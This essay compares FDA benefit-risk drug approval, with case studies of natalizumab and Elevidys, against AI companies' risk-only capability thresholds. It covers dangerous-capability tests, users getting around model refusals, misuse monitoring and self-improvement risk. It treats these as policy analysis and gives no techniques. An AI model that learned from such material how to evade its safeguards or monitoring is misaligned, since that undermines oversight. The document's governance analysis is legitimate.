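# Weighing benefits against dangers in drug approval and in the release of AI models

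## Two rules for deciding on a dangerous product

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States, approves cancer drugs with side effects that it would not tolerate in a headache pill. Friends of Cancer Research, an American advocacy organisation, gives the example of liver damage. A potential to damage the liver would probably be an unreasonable risk in a mild painkiller, but regulators might accept it in a third-line cancer drug, which patients receive after two earlier treatments have failed, because the disease is much more serious.

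Companies that build the most capable AI models mostly follow a different rule. If OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, finds that a new model could help someone with only basic training to make a biological weapon, its policy requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the model is released. The requirement is the same whether the model would speed up the search for cancer drugs or mostly write advertising copy.

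In its benefit-risk assessment, the FDA judges whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks, taking into account the uncertainties in both. The AI companies' procedure is mostly a risk-only rule, meaning that they do not consider the product's benefits when deciding a particular case.

### What "safe" means for a drug

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to file a new drug application. The application contains everything the company has learned about the drug, from animal studies to the last trials in patients, together with the proposed label. According to the FDA's guide for applicants, *New Drug Application (NDA)*, every new drug since 1938 has needed an approved application before going on sale. Each application is for a particular indication, meaning the disease and patient group that the approval will cover. The FDA reviews the manufacturer's studies,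 as the University of North Carolina guide *U.S. New Drug Application & FDA Approvals* explains, and does not test the drug itself.

Once the FDA has accepted the dossier as complete, the review team has six to ten months. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, a guide for patients, a medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal data, and inspectors travel to trial sites to look for invented, altered or withheld results. The team then makes a recommendation, and a senior FDA official decides. If questions remain, the agency can convene a committee of outside experts that includes a patient representative, but the committee only advises. The company receives either an approval or a letter explaining why the FDA has not approved the drug.

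The official has to decide whether the drug is effective and whether it is safe. Under the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a company shows that a drug is safe by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks when doctors and patients use it as the label prescribes. A law that required drugs to be harmless would keep all of them off the market, because any drug can do harm. The agency's reviewers lay out the evidence in a standard table, then weigh it by judgment rather than by formula. The headache pill does badly because the FDA tolerates less toxicity when patients already have many milder options. The agency is also stricter with preventive medicines, since the people who take them may be healthy.

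The Supreme Court has read the law the same way. In 1975, cancer patients and their spouses sued to stop the government from blocking shipments of Laetrile, a name for substances related to a compound in fruit kernels. No adequate study had shown that Laetrile worked against cancer. An appeals court sided with the patients, reasoning that "safe" and "effective" had no sensible meaning for people who would die of their cancer regardless of treatment. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Marshall (1979) wrote in *U.S. v. Rutherford* that the FDA generally considers a drug safe when the expected therapeutic gain justifies the risk. He added that a drug is unsafe for anyone, including the dying, if the possibility of benefit does not offset its potential to kill or injure.

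On this reading, a nearly harmless substance can fail the test. A patient who gives up chemotherapy for an inert product may die as a result, and Marshall counted that death among the product's dangers. Weighing benefits against dangers can therefore justify approving a toxic drug, and it also rules out any product with no benefit, however mild.

The practice also predates 1962, when Congress formally required that drugs work. According to a Senate report from that year, which Marshall quotes, the FDA already asked for proof of effectiveness when a drug would occasionally have lethal effects, "so that only its usefulness would justify the risks". The Court returned to Marshall's test in 2000, in a case about cigarettes; Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* reproduces the passage.

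### What an AI company measures

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 as examples. The frontier has since moved, and by late 2026 OpenAI's main model was GPT-6 Astra. Many abilities of such models are dual-use, meaning that they serve both protective and harmful purposes. A model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins.

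Developers deal with this through a safety framework, a published policy on how the company tests its models for severe risks and responds to them. The main tool is the dangerous-capability test. OpenAI ran one on GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for biology and drug development that it launched on 30 October 2026 and gives only to organisations it has approved. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported the results of the test, which covered knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI put each question to the model 32 times and took the most frequent answer. The model got 78.3% right, with refusals counted as wrong answers.

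A model may refuse a question it could have answered, though, and a determined user may get around the refusal. OpenAI therefore computed a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate the ability that safety training may hide. That score was 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as indicating "High" capability, the lower of its two danger levels. With the same adjustment, the model passed the mark in three of four such evaluations, and OpenAI kept it in the High category.

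OpenAI also tested how useful the model is, and it scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, compared with 28.9% for its predecessor. This gain did not affect the High rating, which is based only on the danger tests.

Such tests measure what a model can do but not how much harm will follow, and OpenAI cautions that they are not a complete examination of a model's capacity to cause biological harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that the harm also depends on how many malicious people there are, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared.

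A company could adopt two kinds of limit. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers specified safeguards or a halt once a model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from an industry body, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues offer a template: a model must not increase, by more than a given number of percentage points, the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Aviation has had limits of this kind for decades. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

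Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, since people ultimately care about harm, but they are much harder to apply to AI. Aviation regulators have long records of accidents and understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI companies have few past incidents and depend on risk models and expert opinion. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to guide how they set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide about a model. Most companies have adopted capability thresholds, though it is unclear whether those thresholds keep the risk acceptable.

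The two systems also differ in who decides. A drug company has to convince an agency, whereas OpenAI's own leadership makes the final decision, after a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation.

### Crossing a threshold is not a ban

A company may usually release a model that crosses a capability threshold if it has sufficient safeguards in place. OpenAI requires these safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development as well for a model at the upper level, Critical. In its *Path to Astra* announcement of September 2026, OpenAI named Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and set out the stronger safeguards under which it would release the model.

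Two months later OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. Mozilla had begun to release fixes, but the same findings would have been useful to an attacker.

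Some thresholds forbid any activity that exceeds them. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and below one in a million it is "broadly acceptable". Many industries that use two such limits require operators to reduce risks between them as far as is reasonably practicable. The upper limit applies however much it would cost to meet. A capability threshold, by contrast, delays a release only until the safeguards are good enough. If the company cannot build adequate safeguards, the threshold becomes a ban in practice, and some frameworks provide for a pause in that case.

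The people who set a risk-only rule may still have considered benefits. Legislators, for example, may consider the value of fast travel when they set a speed limit, but the officer who enforces it does not ask whether a trip was worth the risk. Koessler and colleagues note that greater benefits can justify a higher, and so less strict, threshold. They also describe a company that keeps a threshold even though its risk estimates suggest it is too lax, because the capability in question does substantial good. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions, in its entry on biological and chemical dangers, that the same capabilities unlock discoveries and cures. The people who set OpenAI's threshold clearly knew about these benefits, though this doesn't prove that the benefits influenced it.

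"Risk-only" therefore describes what a company considers when it judges a particular model. If the company sets its threshold with the benefits of an ordinary model in mind, it applies the same risk limit to an exceptionally valuable model as to a nearly useless one.

These policies are also changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, so its present wording may not last. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began in 2026 to publish judgments that do weigh benefits.

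### Whose harm, and compared with what

Most of a drug's harm falls on the patient who takes it, usually with a doctor's advice and a list of side effects. With AI models, the gravest fears concern third-party harm, which is harm to people who neither use the product nor chose to accept its risk. For example, someone could engineer a disease with a model's help and infect strangers. The FDA also considers third-party harm when it evaluates some drugs. For opioids and other controlled substances, it takes into account misuse and accidental exposure among people who were not prescribed the drug. For vaccines and other products against communicable disease, it considers the risk of transmission.

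Any verdict on a product also depends on the comparator, the existing treatment, model or tool it is judged against. For a new painkiller, the obvious comparators are the painkillers already in the pharmacy. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools of 2021 as its comparator. According to the text quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, a model reaches the threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could do with unlimited access to those tools. Because the year is fixed, a model can reach the threshold today even if rival models already give novices the same help.

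The answer could be different if the model is compared with today's rivals. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. If a free model already gives an attacker a working recipe, a second model with the same recipe adds little risk. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this measure where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, but they insist on stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also warn that if every company counts the models it expects from its competitors as part of the background risk, each can behave recklessly on the ground that the others will.

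Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, the residual risk comes from the one that gets through. A company that releases a frontier model always accepts some residual risk, and the word "sufficiently" in OpenAI's rule leaves open how much. An FDA official who accepts the residual risk of a toxic cancer drug can point to the patients who will live longer because of the drug. The head of an AI company who accepts the residual risk of a model has test results, a description of the safeguards and perhaps an estimate of what attackers could do without the model. A risk-only rule does not consider the people the model would help.

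## How the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms

In 2012 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, which required the FDA to use a "structured risk-benefit assessment framework" when reviewing new drugs. Congress wanted reviewers to weigh benefits and risks in a balanced way, communicate them, and decide consistently. The act specified that this requirement should not alter the criteria for approval. Companies therefore still had to prove the same things, and the law changed only how the agency organises and records its reasoning.

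Two FDA centers approve medicines. The Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, whose work includes vaccines, blood products and gene therapies, put the framework into its review documents in 2013, and the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research followed in 2015. In October 2023 the agency published its final guidance for drug companies on weighing benefits against harms. In the Federal Register (2023), it described the changes from its 2021 draft as clarifications and editorial changes. The guidance isn't binding, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA still listed this version on its website in March 2026.

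### A table with two columns

The framework is a table that a reviewer fills in from top to bottom. The top rows cover the condition and its existing treatments. The rows below cover the new drug's benefit, then its risks and how to manage them. In each row, the reviewer puts the evidence and uncertainties on the left and the conclusions and reasons on the right. An overall conclusion goes at the bottom.

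A reviewer might complete the table like this for an invented epilepsy drug that can damage the bone marrow:

| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Uncontrolled seizures cause injuries and some deaths. Few studies have followed elderly patients. | The disease is serious. |
| Current treatment options | Existing drugs control seizures in most patients, but some patients keep having them. | Those patients need another option. |
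| Benefit | In a 12-week trial, patients on the drug had half as many seizures as patients on placebo. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts. | The benefit matters to patients, at least in the short term. |
| Risk and risk management | Bone marrow failure occurred in 3 of 1,500 patients. Regular blood tests might catch it early, but the company did not try them in its trials. | The risk is life-threatening. Monitoring may reduce it. |
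| Conclusions regarding benefit-risk | The data are good on seizures and thin on bone marrow failure. | Benefits outweigh risks for patients whose seizures continue on other drugs, but not for newly diagnosed patients. |

The disease and the existing treatments come first because they largely determine how much risk is tolerable. If every patient had a harmless alternative, three cases of bone marrow failure would probably prevent this drug's approval. The two columns also let outsiders who disagree with the decision check whether they dispute the data or the reviewer's interpretation of it.

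The table contains no scores. The FDA calls its assessment "a qualitative, subjective judgment", so two reviewers can agree on everything in the left-hand column and still recommend opposite decisions. A company may also submit a calculation, such as one that weights benefits and harms by how much patients care about each. The agency may take the result into account, but it doesn't determine the decision. Jim Smith, the director of the agency's Office of New Drug Policy, explained in the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that there is no set formula because every situation is different.

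Reviewers also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. They often do not know how frequently a rare side effect occurs or whether the benefit lasts for years. The FDA tolerates more uncertainty if the disease is serious and has few treatments, and it may accept smaller trials if the disease is so rare that companies struggle to find participants. It can also grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement, such as a protein level, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. For a mild disease with several treatments, the agency expects firmer evidence of both benefits and risks.

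The guidance allows greater risk or uncertainty for serious diseases, but only if the company has met the legal standard of substantial evidence that the drug works. Patients' need for a treatment can make a weak safety record more acceptable, but it does not count as evidence that the drug works.

### Reasons to approve a dangerous drug

Many assessments are easy, such as when a drug has an important benefit and the evidence shows no serious risk. For drugs with serious risks, the FDA gives examples of findings that may still justify approval.

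The case for a dangerous drug is stronger if trials show a direct effect on the outcome that matters most in a serious disease, such as survival. The FDA advises companies that expect serious side effects to measure how patients feel, function or survive, or to use a surrogate measure whose link to those outcomes is well understood. An advantage over existing treatments also strengthens the case. A toxic drug that is no better than other drugs on average still has an advantage if it works in patients who haven't responded to those drugs.

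A company can also show that doctors will be able to control the risk, for example by testing patients' blood regularly or by not giving the drug to people with weak kidneys. The FDA can put warnings on the label or require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of further conditions for drugs with serious risks. It considers a safeguard uncertain if nobody has studied it in a trial, or if doctors would struggle to carry it out in ordinary practice. In its guidance, the FDA therefore advises companies to include in their trials the safeguards they expect to use after approval.

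Sometimes a drug does more harm than good among patients in general but not in a particular group. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, a drug greatly helps 100 and seriously injures 150. A genetic test identifies 200 of them, including 90 of the patients the drug helps but only 10 of those it injures. If the benefit and the injury are about equally important, the drug is not worth giving to all 1,000 but is well worth giving to the 200. The FDA can then approve it only for patients whom the test identifies.

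Restricting a drug to protect the patients it would harm only works if they are different from the patients who benefit. Sometimes a drug's intended action in the body also causes the harm, so the patients who respond best are the most likely to be harmed. Reviewers have to check for this, because excluding those patients would also remove most of the benefit.

A lower dose may preserve most of the benefit with much less toxicity. It also helps if patients can tell early whether a drug works. Someone who takes a drug for pain or itching will soon notice if it has no effect and can stop before running the risk for years, whereas someone who takes a pill to prevent a heart attack can't tell whether it is working.

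### Healthy users and willing patients

The FDA tolerates less risk in preventive medicines partly because few of the people who take them would have gotten the disease. If 10,000 healthy people take a drug against a disease that would have struck 20 of them, even a perfect drug can help only those 20. If it seriously injures one user in 200, it injures 50. A treatment with the same injury rate, given to 10,000 people who already had the disease, would also injure 50 but could help thousands. FDA policy director Smith gives a similar case, of a drug that many healthy people would take for symptoms that go away by themselves, where the alternative is to wait a short time.

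Some very sick patients would accept a risk that the FDA won't. The agency judges a drug for the whole group of patients the company proposes to treat, while a patient and a doctor judge one person's circumstances. The FDA says it may refuse a drug that some patients want if the benefits are modest or vary greatly from patient to patient, and if doctors cannot predict or prevent serious, irreversible harm. It would refuse a drug that it expects to do more harm than good in the group overall when nobody can tell in advance which patients would benefit.

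The FDA lets patients' preferences influence its decision, which partly answers the objection that adults should decide for themselves which risks to run with their own bodies. It encourages companies to survey patients about which benefits matter most and what dangers they would accept in return, particularly when patients differ widely or may see things differently from their doctors. If patients report that an improvement matters a great deal to them, the FDA considers that when judging the size of the benefit. Such surveys can't replace evidence that the drug works, because a patient who accepts a one-in-100 chance of death in return for a cure has not agreed to run that risk for an ineffective drug. The Supreme Court's Laetrile decision rested on a similar concern.

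The objection is stronger when a drug clearly helps some people but no one can identify them beforehand. By refusing approval, the FDA then protects the patients the drug would have injured but denies it to those it would have helped. If doctors can identify who is likely to benefit, the conflict mostly disappears, because the agency can approve the drug, describe on the label how benefits and risks differ between groups, and leave the decision to each patient and doctor.

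### Harm to people who never took the drug

For most drugs, the FDA asks what will happen if patients use the product as the label describes. That question is too narrow for an opioid painkiller. A patient may take it exactly as prescribed, recover, and leave the remaining tablets in a cupboard where a teenager finds them. This falls outside the labeled use, but it happens often enough to be a predictable result of approving the drug.

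The FDA therefore considers opioids' broader effect on public health. Its 2019 draft guidance listed the risks of misuse, abuse, opioid use disorder, accidental exposure and overdose "for both patients and others". Congress had already recognised in the SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act of 2018 that the agency may count the risks of misuse and abuse when it assesses any controlled substance.

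The same issue arises with communicable diseases, where the FDA counts the risk of transmission. If a diagnostic product wrongly clears an infected person, that person misses treatment and may infect colleagues and relatives who had no part in the decision. The guidance suggests that companies might model the effects of such false negatives on public health, since a clinical trial that follows only its participants may not capture them.

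In these cases the FDA adds the harm to other people to the patients' own risks and weighs the total against the benefits. It can still approve an opioid that relieves severe pain even though some people will misuse it. The guidance doesn't specify how to weigh one patient's relief against another person's overdose, so the agency has to use its judgment here too. These cases are the agency's closest precedents for third-party harm from AI models, although one bottle of tablets can hurt fairly few people.

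### Natalizumab: approved, withdrawn and approved again

The FDA continues to assess a drug after approving it. New evidence comes from doctors' reports, further studies and experience with similar drugs, and the agency may respond by changing the label, adding or lifting a REMS, or requiring another study. In rare cases it removes the drug from the market. A company that learns of a potentially serious danger should report it promptly rather than wait for its next periodic report.

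In 2004 the FDA approved natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, for relapsing forms of multiple sclerosis, a progressively disabling disease of the nervous system. Smith says in the FDA podcast that the trial results were very promising and the drug looked acceptably safe on the data available. A few months after the approval, two patients on natalizumab developed a life-threatening brain infection that the trials had not revealed. In 2005 the manufacturer voluntarily withdrew the drug, suspended all its trials, and began an extensive safety assessment.

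Trials can easily miss a rare side effect. Suppose a drug causes a fatal infection in one of every 1,000 patients. In a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people, there is a 37% chance that no case will appear. With 3,000 people, the chance is still about 5%. Once the drug is on sale, tens of thousands of patients may take it, and cases begin to appear. A clean trial therefore shows that the rate of any unseen side effect is probably low, but not that it is zero. The FDA may accept that uncertainty when the drug treats a disabling disease.

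After the withdrawal, the agency had to reassess natalizumab, now with much worse known risks. It reviewed new information and held a public meeting of its advisory committee to hear from experts, patients, families and healthcare providers. It concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks, and the drug returned in 2006 under a risk mitigation strategy. Patients would have to undergo regular evaluation during treatment, and a new safety study would gather more information about the risk of brain infections.

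Natalizumab looked more dangerous in 2006 than in 2004, but the FDA allowed it back on the market because multiple sclerosis was still disabling people, the drug still helped them, and doctors now knew what to look for. Regular evaluation could not guarantee that no one else would fall ill. The agency asked for a study of how often that would happen, so it clearly accepted some remaining risk, which in this case fell on the same patients who stood to benefit.

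### Elevidys: a disputed benefit

The decision on natalizumab was easier because trials had shown a convincing benefit. But FDA staff disagreed about whether Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, had any benefit.

Duchenne muscular dystrophy mostly affects boys, about one in 3,600 of them. A faulty gene leaves their muscles without working dystrophin, a protein that helps keep muscle cells intact. Most patients can no longer walk by early adolescence and die in their thirties, according to *Failed Trials, Yet Full Approval of a DMD Gene Therapy* (Abrams, Ramachandran and Steinbrook, 2025), a critical report from the advocacy group Public Citizen. Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, uses a modified virus to carry a gene for a shortened version of dystrophin into the body. Patients receive a single infusion, priced at more than $3 million.

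In the first important trial of Elevidys, 41 boys aged four to seven received either the therapy or a placebo. Those who got the therapy did not score significantly better on a standard scale of movement. Sarepta then applied for accelerated approval, arguing that the boys' muscles were producing the shortened protein. FDA reviewers replied that the amount of protein did not correlate with how well the boys moved, so it was a poor surrogate. Peter Marks, who then ran the centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled them. In June 2023 he approved Elevidys for four- and five-year-olds who could walk, on condition that Sarepta complete a second trial.

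That trial enrolled 125 boys and also missed its main goal. The treated boys gained on average 0.65 points more than the others on a 34-point scale, Abrams and colleagues report. If Elevidys had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one trial in four. Sarepta pointed to other measurements on which the treated boys did better. They took about half a second less to get up from the floor and to cover ten metres, tasks that had taken roughly 3.5 and 4.9 seconds at the start.

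According to BioPharma Dive, three FDA review teams and two senior officials recommended rejecting Sarepta's application to widen the approval. They objected that the therapy had failed on the main measure, which the company had named in advance. Reviewers put most weight on that measure because, when researchers measure many things, a few will usually look good by luck. Two clinical reviewers, Mike Singer and Xiaofei Wang, wrote that they could not reliably tell the other improvements from chance. The randomised trials had also included no patients who were unable to walk, as MedCity News pointed out, although Sarepta wanted to sell the therapy to them too.

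Marks read the same numbers and found the secondary results "compelling". Based on historical data, he thought even a small gain over placebo was meaningful in someone with Duchenne. He also considered that a better therapy might take years to arrive, and that the boys' muscles would decline irreversibly while they waited, especially in those who could no longer walk and had few or no other treatments. In June 2024 he gave Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who couldn't. About 80% of Americans with Duchenne became eligible.

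His argument about waiting is serious, but it assumes that the therapy works. If so, boys lose muscle they won't recover with each year of delay, but otherwise waiting only spares them the side effects. The guidance allows extra uncertainty for a disease like Duchenne once a company has supplied substantial evidence of effectiveness, and the reviewers objected that Sarepta had not done so. Marks relied partly on a link between protein levels and the time boys took to get up, but Abrams and colleagues note that it was not statistically significant. They add that a rival therapy from Pfizer produced plenty of the shortened protein in patients' muscles without improving their movement.

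#### The deaths of 2025

In March 2025 a boy with Duchenne died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and a second death followed in June. The FDA (2025) later described how both patients, who were unable to walk, had raised liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage, and went into hospital less than two months after treatment. On 15 June Sarepta stopped shipping the therapy for patients who could not walk, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*. A third patient, a 51-year-old, then died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta therapy, which used the same type of virus to treat a different muscular dystrophy.

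On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, including those for boys who could walk. It also halted Sarepta's trials in the other disease. Vinay Prasad, who by then held Marks's old post, said the agency would not allow products whose harms exceed their benefits. Sarepta at first refused to stop the shipments, arguing that its data showed no new danger in boys who could walk, but then complied.

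The pause for those boys lasted only days. An eight-year-old in Brazil had also died after receiving Elevidys, but investigators there and at the FDA concluded that the therapy was not the cause. On 28 July the FDA recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) reported two days later that these shipments had resumed, but patients who could not walk still had no access.

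In November the FDA wrote that division into a new label, which removed the indication for patients who could not walk and kept the one for patients aged four and over who could. The label now has a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, about fatal liver failure. It recommends that patients have weekly liver tests for at least three months after the infusion and stay near a suitable hospital for at least two. Doctors should not give Elevidys to patients with certain gene deletions, and the label advises against it for those with existing liver impairment or a recent infection. Sarepta must also follow about 200 treated patients for at least a year to measure the risk of serious liver injury.

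The new label combines several measures from the guidance: a narrower group of patients, closer monitoring, and a study to reduce uncertainty. Limiting the drug to patients who can walk makes sense given both the harms and the benefits, because the deaths had occurred among patients who could not walk, and no randomised trial had shown that Elevidys helped them. The known danger was smaller for the boys who could walk, but the evidence of benefit was still what the reviewers had rejected in 2024. In its two November announcements, the FDA described the liver injuries in detail but did not explain how large a benefit it now sees in either group.

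In January 2026 Sarepta reported more favourable results from three years after treatment. It said that boys' ability to get up from the floor had declined 73% more slowly than in a comparison group. BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment* reports a 70% slower decline on the ten-metre test. These effects are much larger than those the trial found after one year. However, the boys in the original placebo group had received Elevidys after that first year, so no untreated group remained and Sarepta compared the treated boys with patients from outside the trial. Such comparisons are unreliable because Duchenne progresses at very different speeds in different boys. The new data make a lasting benefit more plausible, but they cannot settle the question as a successful randomised trial would have.

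The company also hopes to win back approval for patients who cannot walk. In the spring of 2026, it began treating the first of about 25 such patients in a study that adds sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, to reduce the risk of liver injury (Sarepta Therapeutics, 2026). In August, the company expected to finish enrolment by the end of the year and to have results from the first 12 weeks in early 2027 (Sarepta Therapeutics, 2026). The study could show whether adding sirolimus looks promising, but it is too small to rule out rare deaths, just as trials of natalizumab could miss a rare infection.

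### Are the judgments consistent?

Critics of the FDA have drawn very different lessons from Elevidys. Abrams and colleagues think that the agency was too lenient and that one official, Marks, had too much power. They want stronger approval standards, and they want to make it much harder for a leader to overrule the consensus of the scientists assigned to a drug, as Marks did twice with Elevidys. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, another senior official, overruled reviewers to approve Exondys 51, an earlier Duchenne drug from the same company, and several reviewers left the agency afterwards.

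The FDA generally answers the charge of inconsistency by saying that each case is different. Smith's explanation that there is no set formula is a good reason for treating a cancer drug differently from a headache pill. It is a weaker defence in the case of Elevidys, because Marks and his reviewers were looking at the same drug, disease and trials. They disagreed about how much a failed main result should matter when patients have little time. The framework requires officials to explain how they answer that question, but it doesn't provide an answer.

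Marks's defenders could reply that someone has to make the final decision, and that reviewers can be wrong too. A rule that made their consensus nearly impossible to overturn would guard against a reckless director, but it would also protect the decision of a review team that gave too little weight to patients' needs. CureDuchenne, a patient group, welcomed the wider approval because families urgently needed something that might slow the disease. Such groups represent the people who live with both the disease and the side effects, so their view deserves weight. But their view is better evidence of how much families would value a benefit than of whether Elevidys provides one.

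Others thought the FDA was too strict in July 2025. BioSpace's opinion article *Balancing Safety Access in Rare Disease* complained that the agency had treated the decision as a choice between halting all shipments and allowing all of them, although the risks differed between patients who could walk and those who couldn't. The article called for emergency procedures that would let the FDA restrict a product for one group at a time. The complaint is partly unfair, because the FDA had recognized the difference. On the day it asked Sarepta for the full halt, it also told the company to limit the indication to patients who could walk. The agency was still investigating whether the therapy was safe for them, and three people had died after receiving the same type of virus, so a short pause was defensible.

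The way the pause ended is harder to defend. According to Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys*, the agency explained that the Brazilian boy's death was unrelated to the therapy but did not address the three earlier deaths that had prompted its request for a pause. None of those three patients could walk, which might have justified a different rule for boys who could, but that was already true when the agency made its request ten days earlier.

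The charge of secrecy is less convincing for the approval itself. The FDA publishes review documents for the drugs it approves, and Abrams and colleagues could quote the reviewers' objections and Marks's reply because the agency had released both. Outsiders can see which evidence each side used, where they disagreed and who prevailed, but not how little benefit or how many deaths Marks would have found unacceptable, because the FDA does not ask its officials to set such limits in advance.

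## How AI capability thresholds lead to a decision

Unlike the FDA, AI companies try to set their thresholds before they build the model. A company names a threat, such as a terrorist attack with a pathogen, and works out what ability a model would need to make that attack much more likely. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests each new model for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds the safeguards it has promised, judges the remaining risk, and decides whether to release the model.

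Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the basic form of the promise, in which a company commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying the model if those protections are missing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had proposed such policies in 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, lists METR's proposal among its influences.

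### OpenAI's procedure

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only dangers that meet five conditions. OpenAI must be able to describe a plausible path to the harm and to measure the AI capability that could cause it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or irreparable. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (AI systems that speed up AI research). OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in 2025 and now handles it mainly through its usage rules.

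Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical model creates an unprecedented one. In biology, a model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

OpenAI's obligations for a High model depend on the area. If the model is High in biology, OpenAI must protect it from theft and add safeguards against misuse before release. If it is High in self-improvement, the framework requires only protection from theft. If a model is Critical in any area, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

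OpenAI begins with automated evaluations and sets their pass marks beforehand. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they treat its score as a lower bound on the model's ability, since attackers may later find better ways to draw that ability out. If the results are ambiguous, OpenAI can commission slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders who advise on releases, then makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the pass mark is not decisive by itself.

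Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways someone could use it to cause the harm in question. They choose safeguards for each and decide how to measure whether those safeguards work. OpenAI might argue that users cannot get around the model's refusals, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that it gives the model only to people it trusts. It needs separate safeguards against a model that causes harm without anyone directing it to. The staff then assess the risk that remains.

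OpenAI's advisory group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient by considering the model's ability, the harm that could follow, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group has no instruction to consider benefits. It makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". The chief executive may reject the group's advice or act without it. The framework does not list what he may consider, and nothing in it stops whoever decides from counting benefits. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

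In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, under this system. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's findings that both models were Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and that Astra was the first model it had released publicly at the High level for self-improvement. One cybersecurity test used recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and V8, the engine that runs its JavaScript code. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

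OpenAI responded by tightening the default restrictions on risky requests. It acknowledged that the change hampers some legitimate research into security flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. An FDA reviewer would have to consider a loss like this when judging a drug's benefit, but under OpenAI's framework it has no bearing on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

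### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Meta, the owner of Facebook, published its first Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it still let anyone download its main models. The three companies' rules compare as follows:

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Meta (February 2025) |
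|---|---|---|---|
| What trips the threshold? | The model significantly increases an existing danger (High) or creates a new kind (Critical). | The model has an ability that could bring a heightened risk of severe harm if Google added no safeguards. | The model gives significant help towards a catastrophe (High) or "uniquely" enables one (Critical). |
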